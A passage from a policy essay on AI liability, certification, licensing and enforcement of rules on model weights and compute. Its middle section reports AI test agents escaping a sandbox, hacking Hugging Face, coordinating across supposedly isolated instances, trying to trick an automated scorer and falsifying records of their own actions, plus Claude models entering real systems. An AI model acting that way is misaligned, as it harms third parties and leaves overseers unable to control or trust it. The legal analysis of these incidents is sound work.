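Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks liability can do more than Shavell's analysis suggests. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. Developers would then be strictly liable, and victims wouldn't have to work out which precaution a careful company would have taken. Negligence is a poor test because the answer may still be unknown.

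Strict liability doesn't work when a harm is too big for the company to pay for or leaves no working courts. Weil calls such risks uninsurable. He would add punitive damages in cases of smaller accidents that reveal the same danger, even when nobody acted maliciously or recklessly. The company would then pay for the risk of a disaster while it still had the money.

In the example, the $10 billion company ignores $190 million of the $200 million expected loss. Suppose that the same weakness in its model also has a 1-in-20 chance each year of causing a smaller accident, with $100 million of damage. A court could make the company take account of the missing part by awarding

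$190 million ÷ 0.05 = $3.8 billion

in punitive damages after the smaller accident. The company could pay that. Looking ahead, it would face an extra expected cost of $190 million a year and would buy the $50 million precaution, assuming that the precaution prevented both kinds of accident.

The idea is ingenious, but a jury would need to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be about $38 million.

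The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the award above is 38 times. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury can't punish a defendant for harming people who aren't part of the case, and most people at risk from an AI catastrophe wouldn't be part of it. Courts may sometimes consider harm that could have happened, so Weil's proposal isn't hopeless. A legislature would probably face less constitutional risk if it authorized a civil fine, which a regulator could impose after a near miss.

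There may also be no small accidents to warn of a large one. A model that writes bad code will probably cause many small failures before a large one, but a terrorist who gets usable help with a virus may cause a pandemic at the first attempt. Weil's liability scheme therefore suits recurring faults that cause both small and large harms better than it suits rare, deliberate misuse of published weights, for which licensing or testing before release looks more promising.

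Strict liability could also discourage releases that do more good than harm, because a developer that gives away weights would have to pay for all the resulting harm while others get most of the benefit.

### Certification in return for protection

Ball, by contrast, thinks AI developers should be able to earn protection from liability, at least when customers misuse their models. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone. If someone defrauds thousands of people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company.

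Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety and security standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. A certified developer would be immune from tort suits over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose that immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body found that it had broken the standards. If a private body was itself negligent, the government could revoke its licence, and all the companies it had certified would lose their immunity. Ball hopes this risk would deter developers from choosing the most lenient certifier.

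The immunity would cover only tort claims, so consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply. It also wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as fraud by a system that escaped during testing.

Ball argues in part that lawsuits compensate victims badly, citing estimates that only about half the money from tort litigation reaches them, compared with 85% in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. The criticism is fair, but the vaccine scheme pays people who can't easily sue, and Ball's proposal has no equivalent fund. If the developer in the hospital case was certified and merely careless, the hospital could seek compensation only from the modifier, the start-up and the attacker, and the start-up might be certified too. A small levy on certified companies could pay for such losses.

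The comparison with a phone company is also imperfect, because a phone company doesn't write the fraudster's script. Ball acknowledges that many of the protected industries are heavily regulated, and certification is supposed to take the place of that regulation here. How well the bargain works would therefore depend on the certifiers, whose income would come from the companies they inspect.

He also suggests tiered versions, in which immunity might apply only to incidents below a certain size, for example $500 million of property damage. Above that, the protection might disappear, or the law might merely presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. By Shavell's analysis, these tiers are backwards, because they remove liability where it would deter most. The $10 billion company would be immune for a $400 million accident, which it could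 easily pay for, but could be sued over a $200 billion one, which it couldn't. The threat of that larger lawsuit wouldn't change its behaviour very much. Tiers would still help some victims get paid, but preventing a catastrophe would depend mostly on the certifier's standards.

Legislators could instead tie the tiers to the kind of release, with full immunity for a non-commercial research model and none for an untested frontier model. Either way, open weights would need their own standards, and Ball suggests that a separate private body could write them. In its comments to NTIA, the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2024) discussed a safe harbour specifically for open models, based on certification and testing.

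### A safe harbour that isn't about accidents

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, uses the same phrase to mean something different. The leading laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the distillation of their models. The institute's October 2026 paper, *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, proposes granting this protection but requiring companies that use it to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed independent risk evaluations.

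The scheme is meant to give developers an American alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek, whose weights have become the usual starting point around the world. The hospital could still sue over a model released under it, because protection from antitrust law is no defence to a negligence claim. But the independent evaluation would be useful evidence that the developer had been careful. The scheme could also help victims if attackers switched to American models, since a hospital in Ohio has a better chance of collecting damages from a company in California than from one in Hangzhou.

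### The SAFE AI Act and the charge that it would end open weights

Congress has been moving towards more liability. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In the Senate, members of both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse those models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

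The most ambitious proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. Its three House sponsors, one of them a Republican, released a discussion draft on 2 December 2026 (Targeted News Service). The bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, even internal deployment. Models would also have to meet federal safety standards. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

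As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This part of the bill may not apply to the hospital's case if the attacker asked for intrusion code and got it, because the model did what its user intended. It fits better if a security firm tells an AI agent to test one network and the agent breaks into a hospital's instead.

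Critics say the bill would end open-weight release. The liability rule could have that effect for powerful models if it made the original developer pay for harm caused by an agent that a stranger had retrained and was running on a private machine. No developer could price that risk, let alone control it. Congress could avoid the problem by ending the developer's liability once someone substantially modifies the model, as long as trivial fine-tuning doesn't count as substantial modification.

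The safety standards may be a bigger threat to open weights than the lawsuits. Few highly capable open models could pass with current techniques if they had to stay safe after hostile fine-tuning, but testing them only as shipped would miss the danger in case (c). The charge is therefore plausible for the most capable models but exaggerated for open weights in general, since the bill is about frontier AI. Developers would have some time to adapt. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

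### How far a licence reaches

Developers can also try to allocate responsibility through licences. Open-weight releases usually come with one, as ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* notes, but the terms vary widely. Meta's Llama licences forbid using the models to create malware and require anyone who passes a model on to include the terms. The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI chose for its gpt-oss models, permits use for any purpose and disclaims the developer's liability.

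A licence can bind later users through contract or copyright, but a contract binds only people who agree to it. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on a file-sharing network, although Meta had licensed them only to approved researchers. The people who downloaded the leaked file had not agreed to Meta's terms.

Copyright reaches further than a contract because it applies to everyone who copies a work, even if they never agreed to any terms. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. People had written the model-railway software in that case, and American copyright requires a human author. An automated process produces model weights, so it is doubtful that the developer has any copyright in them to license. If the developer has none, someone who finds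 a copy without accepting the licence may be free to ignore its terms.

Licences work better between businesses. The developer could require the start-up to check its customers, carry insurance and reimburse the developer for any damages that result from the start-up's carelessness. These terms are useful if the start-up has money and the developer knows who it is. But the hospital never accepted the licence, so a disclaimer of liability in it can't take away the hospital's right to sue. A clause forbidding hackers to use the model might even help the hospital, as evidence that the developer had foreseen the attack.

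## What if an AI agent causes harm before any release?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody had published the weights of the models behind the agents, and no customer had sent a prompt, so neither rules on releasing models nor rules on answering customers covered the break-in. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also entered other organisations' systems.

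### The break-in and Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers, and relied on an isolated environment, or sandbox, to contain them. The agents got out, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's servers, partly by using stolen credentials. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a stronger, unreleased model. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

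OpenAI invited two staff from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that benchmark errors had made impossible, and they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. OpenAI first said that the agents were seeking the test answers. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

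METR took no payment for the work, but OpenAI set which dates METR could examine and could redact non-public information. METR also admits that it made some judgment calls partly because it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, though it stands by its conclusions.

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left access open, so Claude treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs to find these cases but missed a fourth. It later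 reported that this case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and came to light in August, while staff were collecting transcripts for METR.

These cases were not unusual. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Which laws applied?

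The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal hacking law, and its main offences require somebody to intentionally access a computer without permission. OpenAI's staff apparently didn't intend that, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company didn't know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. A company normally commits a crime through the acts and intentions of its people, and an AI agent isn't one of them. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done what the agents did, an indictment or sanctions would eventually follow. Victims can also sue under the Act, but they have to prove a violation, and the Act rules out claims for negligently designed software.

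An ordinary negligence claim looks more promising. Unlike the hospital, Hugging Face wouldn't have to deal with an anonymous attacker or a stranger who had altered the model, because OpenAI ran the agents itself and kept records. Switching off the filters wasn't necessarily careless, since a test with them on would have measured the filters as well as the model. But a company that deliberately removes one safeguard needs to be surer of the others, so the claim would concern the sandbox and the monitoring. Like the hospital, Hugging Face might struggle to recover the cost of investigating and repairing the breach if a court treated it as purely financial loss. In Anthropic's cases, the evaluation partner might share the fault.

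A victim also has to know whom to sue. The January incident came to light about seven months later, and only because Anthropic was reviewing its own transcripts.

Compulsory incident reporting could help with that, but KQED reports that California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and according to KQED it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, unless this happens in an evaluation meant to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking, so the exclusion may not cover deception during the test. METR later found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. OpenAI could reply that the agents were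 trying to fool a scorer rather than OpenAI, or that the deception didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, as the law requires. Any required report would have gone to the state's emergency office, not to the public.

SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and to send the state summaries of their assessments. But "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, and the break-in was apparently far below that. The state can also penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but whether an incident breaks the framework depends on what the company chose to promise in it.

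The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to manage systemic risks, including those that arise from development, but it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A provider preparing a model for sale can't ignore the Act before launch, but a test on a model that nobody has decided to sell is probably outside it. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, the Act would apply more readily to it than to the stronger model alongside it, even though the stronger model poses more risk. The Commission couldn't fine providers of these models until August.

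### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two broad laws that are much older than the technology. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares.

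Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI allegedly knew that its models behaved unpredictably and could hack, removed their protections for experiments, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. Meanwhile, it assured the public that it tested models under strict control. Because the state is suing over the company's own choices and statements, it doesn't need to prove what an agent intended, or even that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face.

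The claim about misleading statements is more conventional. If OpenAI promised to monitor its experiments constantly, a court can check the records to see whether it did. A general promise to take safety seriously would be much harder to prove false.

The nuisance claim is more ambitious. Courts have long treated gunpowder stored too close to houses as a nuisance, and the comparison is reasonable, because Bonta complains that everyone with an internet connection has to bear the risk of OpenAI's experiments. But the state must show a continuing danger to many people, and Hugging Face was one company. Bonta points to later attacks, including one on a foreign government's health database, and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI can answer that it has since strengthened its safeguards. A court may also worry that this theory would make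 almost any company with insecure software a public nuisance.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the state is singling it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. This is a weak legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. The court held the owner responsible even though most tug companies didn't supply radios, since a whole industry can be careless. If every laboratory knew of the problem, the harm was also easier to foresee.

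The reply is stronger as a complaint about policy, because an order against OpenAI wouldn't bind its competitors. Four nonprofit groups had filed a broader suit on 12 November, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property, but California's highest court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to deal with the problem.

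Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 escapes as one violation, OpenAI would owe

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

which it would hardly notice. Counting every user whom a statement misled would produce a vastly larger sum. Bonta also wants the profits from the risky practices and an order changing how OpenAI works. Such an order would probably matter most, but it would leave a judge without technical staff supervising how a laboratory tests its models.

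### The Senate's answer to missing intent

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, put forward the AI Agent Accountability Act around a subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026 to change the hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the bill's terms. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of it. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that current law is hard to apply to hacking that no human intended.

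OpenAI was both developer and operator in July. The developer test fits much better, because OpenAI was running an evaluation to find out how well its models could hack. The argument would then be about whether its precautions were reasonable, much as in a negligence case. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley also wants product-liability standards for AI developers. This puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

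Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. American courts sometimes convict managers who intended no harm. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a warehouse, but he was only fined $250. Imprisoning someone for what they should have known is much harsher, and it might discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic's lawyers might have objected to a search of 141,006 test runs if each discovery could have become evidence in a criminal trial. Congress could reduce this problem by protecting companies that report promptly, while keeping the heaviest penalties for those that hide an attack or let one continue.

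### Rules that attach to the company

A year before the break-in, Dean Ball, who proposed the certification scheme discussed earlier, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should start with the developer. For example, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that the law could apply to a company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Such a company would owe duties covering its activities as a whole.

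They think this tracks risk better than counting the operations in a training run. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, which beat many leading models at coding although it was almost certainly too small to meet the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Models of that kind also improve when they get more computing power while answering, which a count of training operations doesn't capture. It is also open to dispute whether the count includes failed runs or the computing power used to generate artificial training data, so a company could choose the answers that keep it just below the threshold.

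Ball and Ramakrishnan's second argument is that some dangers aren't properties of a model. An employee might sabotage a safety system, a spy might steal a secret training method, or dozens of small models might together do what none could do alone. Rules on use also can't deal with deception that arises during training, since there may be no user yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI laboratories with banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because its failure can make a safe account risky overnight. They can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

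The Hugging Face case supports the second argument better than the first. Agents running on more than one model took part, and the causes included impossible tasks, a weak sandbox and poor monitoring. The models contributed too. OpenAI warns in its technical report that persistence, though valuable, can amplify misalignment. But a compute threshold and a spending threshold would both have covered OpenAI. SB 53 already combines a model-based trigger with duties on the company. The break-in probably fell outside its reporting requirement because the harm threshold is so high, not because the law failed to cover OpenAI.

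Compute also has advantages as a trigger. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* argues that it correlates strongly with capability within a given type of model, is fairly easy to verify, and exempts small developers because large training runs are expensive. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that when progress relied on scale, regulators could see who was advancing and roughly predict the result. Those benefits shrink as developers find other ways to improve models. A spending threshold should need less frequent revision than a compute threshold, but accountants could dispute it too, for example by booking research as product development.

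Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties without choosing among them. A light law would require a company to regularly disclose any dangerous capabilities it had found in models it was training, storing or using, and to give extra notice of major decisions. Nobody would have to decide whether an altered model counted as a new one. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for risky decisions. The strictest would resemble the licensing of nuclear plants.

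For experiments like OpenAI's, a useful rule would require an independent check of the sandbox before anyone switches off the filters. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation. If this were compulsory, investigators would no longer need an invitation from the company they were examining.

One version of the idea, which Lawfare describes and the executive branch is actively considering, is an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Its decisions could be appealed to a government supervisor and then to federal court. The Cato Institute cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers, as an example. Such a body could draw on the laboratories' expertise, but the laboratories might also capture it.

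California had already tried a limited form of company-level regulation. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The Hugging Face break-in still happened. This suggests that a committee that reviews models may not notice what is happening in a test, though one failure doesn't discredit company-level rules.

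### Small, split and foreign developers

A $1 billion trigger has the advantage of exempting start-ups, but that includes a start-up that downloads a capable model, removes its refusals and tests agents on a badly isolated network. Ball and Ramakrishnan plausibly expect the newest dangers to appear first at the largest companies, but cheaper models later gain the same abilities. They concede that they "do not have any very good answer" for risky models behind the frontier, beyond investing heavily in defences. General negligence law would still apply to the start-up, though it might have little money to pay damages.

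Contractors are another gap, since the connection that let Claude reach the internet was in a third party's test environment. A law could make Anthropic responsible for checking its contractors, much as banks must check theirs. Such a law would be harder to apply to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model then took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

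Splitting up a company is easier to deal with. A developer spending $1.2 billion could divide it among three subsidiaries at $400 million each, so that none reached the trigger. Banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that an artificial split would be obvious. Two independent companies that each spend $600 million and share the resulting model would be harder to cover. Neither controls the other, so the law would have to count spending on joint projects.

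Open-weight publishers abroad are the most serious problem. A statute could define a Chinese laboratory as a covered developer, but American officials couldn't inspect its offices or interview its risk officer, and the weights would reach American users anyway. 葉 reports that the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons, though that doesn't prove the information would have worked. Even good supervision of American laboratories therefore leaves out some models that Americans can download. The law could instead put duties on companies that host or deploy such models, but many of them would be well below the spending threshold.

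### Does this replace the choice between weights and outputs?

When an AI agent causes harm during internal testing or use, the choice between weights and outputs largely doesn't apply, because there is no release of weights to license and there are no answers to customers to filter. It makes sense to regulate how the company isolates its agents, who monitors them and whom it tells when something goes wrong. Civil liability can attach to the same conduct without treating the model as a defective product.

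Elsewhere, if the law applies to companies rather than models, lawmakers still have to choose between weights and outputs when they write the companies' duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan want less emphasis on models and uses but would keep some rules on both, and they accept that a supervisor of companies would face many of the same questions as a supervisor of models. Lawmakers would still have to specify which weights a company must guard against theft, and include the answers customers receive in any duty to protect them. If a covered company wants to publish its weights, the supervisor has to judge that model, because the company's monitoring and risk officers can't protect anyone from a copy running on someone else's computer.

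## Can either kind of rule be enforced?

Four tests help to predict how well a rule on AI can be enforced, whether it covers the model, its outputs or the company behind them. Can the regulator see the regulated act, identify who did it, reach that person, and undo the result? A speed limit enforced by camera passes the first three, because the camera photographs the car, the number plate leads to the owner, and the fine arrives by post. Nobody can undo the speeding, but the prospect of a fine slows other drivers down. Being unable to undo a breach matters much more when a single breach can do lasting damage.

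### Seeing a large training run

A training run on tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud company already knows who is paying, how many chips they have and for how long. Suppose a customer keeps 20,000 chips busy for 90 days, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

20,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations

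The cloud company can tell from the bill that this customer could have crossed the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but not whether the customer trained one model, trained ten smaller ones or spent the time answering users' questions. To find out, the company would have to ask the customer or study how the chips were communicating.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they are running, describes two proposals that build on this visibility. Egan and Heim would make cloud companies check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks check theirs under money-laundering law. Heim and colleagues add that cloud companies could keep records, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. Neither proposal helps much with developers that own their chips, as Google and Meta do. A regulator knows where to find those companies,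 but has to rely on their own reports or send inspectors.

The United States now applies a version of this idea to foreign customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in effect since 19 November, that requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The cut-off is roughly equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't stay below the cut-off by spreading a job across them. A local subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by renting chips in third countries. BIS has closed part of that gap without waiting for Congress to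 pass the Remote Access Security Act.

The same rule formally abolished ECCN 4E091, the export classification for model weights, which Commerce had stopped enforcing in May 2025. The government has given up its only classification written for weights files while tightening control of the machines that run them. This is at least consistent with what it can enforce, because few companies make advanced chips, and each chip is a physical object that somebody has to ship, house and power.

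### Staying under the threshold

Even a regulator who could see every large training run would miss dangerous models trained with less compute. A law that applies only above a compute threshold doesn't cover those models, so the regulator couldn't enforce it against their developers.

Ansari, citing work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to build a highly capable model that stays below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune someone else's smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or use more computation when the model runs. Developers can also use distillation to stay below the threshold.

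Thresholds also weaken when nobody is trying to evade them, because training requires less computation over time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. After three years, a developer could reproduce a model that once met California's threshold while staying below the EU's lower one.

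Computation at run time is the hardest to capture, because it adds nothing to the training total. Suppose a small model finds a working way into a particular computer system in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

Repeated attempts only help someone who can tell which one worked. They help with hacking, because the intruder can see whether an attempt got in. They would help much less with a recipe for a toxin, where checking each attempt takes a laboratory. Ansari suggests that an ability which needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. These figures are only illustrative, but repeated sampling and longer reasoning do reduce the training needed for a given ability.

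Legislators could lower the compute threshold, but that would cover many more developers, most of them harmless. They could count run-time computation, but much of that happens after release, on other people's machines. They could also test what models can do, which is more accurate but requires someone to have the model. In Ansari's review, Hooker calls compute thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing, while others would keep them as a first screen. Ansari sides with the second group, which seems right, because a threshold is a simple way to find the few companies likely to reach a dangerous ability first, even though it is poor at finding those who reach it with less compute two years later.

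### Stolen and published weights

A thief who copies a weights file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. If the thief publishes the copy, the developer can compare it with the original, and can often recognize even an altered copy because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. If the thief keeps the file private and sells only the model's answers, the developer has much less to compare. Even identifying the thief may not help if the thief is a foreign intelligence service.

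A duty to guard weights is easier to enforce than a ban on stealing them, because enforcing it doesn't require catching a thief. An inspector can visit a known company and check who has access to the weights, whether the company encrypts them, and whether an alarm sounds when terabytes of data leave its network.

Publishing weights, by contrast, is easy to detect, because everyone can see it and the developer usually signs its name, but nobody can undo it. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Microsoft's open letter defending open weights, acknowledges that modified versions of a released model are "difficult to trace or reverse". A regulator can order a website to delete the file, but if 10,000 people have already downloaded it, 100 copies remain even if the regulator finds 99% of them, and anyone who has one can put the model back online.

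A rule on publication therefore has to apply before a model is published, to a developer the regulator has authority over. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should publish advanced models, and large differences in safety practice between countries. A government that restricts its own developers still has to decide how to deal with developers in other countries.

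### The dispute over Kimi K3

The United States faced that decision in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. It matched the best American models in several areas, though not in cybersecurity. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day.

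The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising reporting by the New York Times, lists the options that officials discussed:

- sanctions on Chinese developers of open models
- a trade blacklist
- a ban on American cloud companies doing business with those developers
- limits on which models federal agencies may use.

Some of these ideas were not new. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, Commerce considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025. It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped both plans, along with a security warning and the proposal to make American hosts liable for breaches. Some of those officials had left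 by the time Kimi K3 appeared.

Industry responded quickly with two letters. On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies published one against denying start-ups access to foreign models. The letter on open weights followed two days later, asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". ComplexDiscovery reports that OpenAI and Google were not among the original signatories but joined within a day. The version on Microsoft's website has about 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta and Amazon but not Anthropic.

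Many of the signatories had money at stake. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. Both companies were losing business to cheaper Chinese models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money.

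Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied critics' accusations that the company wanted a ban on open-weight models. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* reports that he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. An American regulator could enforce such a test on Meta but couldn't make Moonshot take one before publishing a model in Shanghai. For Chinese models, the requirement would have to apply to the American companies that host them.

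The administration retreated in stages, first favouring bans on particular models over a blanket ban, then focusing on making American models more competitive. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese laboratory on the Entity List over distillation. It was relying on limits on government purchases, support for American open models, and technical defences that American companies built themselves.

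Those defences affect how anyone could enforce a rule against distillation. In October, after finding what it described as industrial-scale attempts to copy Claude, Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a technique that helps them extract a model's reasoning. Only the provider can see such attempts, and the people behind them use false accounts and intermediaries. A draft bill from Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government name the Chinese and Russian organisations responsible and consider sanctions, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The government would need the provider's logs to identify them, so even this protection for a model's abilities depends on monitoring its outputs.

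### What would a ban on downloads require?

If Congress had banned Kimi K3 anyway, the ban would have been easiest to enforce against companies that run open-weight models on their own computers and sell access to them. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) calls these companies managed inference providers. Regulators could find and fine them, and they choose which models to offer, so they could remove Kimi K3 in an afternoon.

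Websites that host model files could delete the original almost as easily. But the ban would also have to say which descendants it covered. The lawyer JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, asks about a Chinese model improved by an American start-up, and a derivative hosted in Europe. A host can recognise an exact copy automatically, but for a version that has been fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, it would need to compare weights and apply some legal standard of similarity. If the ban included distilled models, their weights might not resemble the original's at all.

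Cloud companies that rent out bare machines would have a harder time enforcing the ban, because their customers load whatever files they like and often encrypt them. The companies would have to inspect private disks or guess from the pattern of computation what a customer is running, and honest customers with confidential data would object.

The last group is people who run the model on their own hardware. They could get the file from a foreign website or a file-sharing network, so the government would need to block websites, search computers or rely on informers. Kimi K3's size makes enforcement a little easier. At one byte per weight, the file takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but loading it for use would take about 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and few individuals own that many. A company or a criminal group with money could still run it, and smaller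 models don't need special hardware.

Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would have avoided some of these difficulties by leaving them to companies' lawyers. Axios' source thought a listing would effectively cut off American access. But the list doesn't formally restrict imports, which include downloads, so much of the effect would come from companies' caution. A large bank would probably stop using the model as soon as its legal position became doubtful. One of Axios' sources described this kind of pressure, through purchasing rules and the threat of blacklisting, as "slower and more durable" than a ban.

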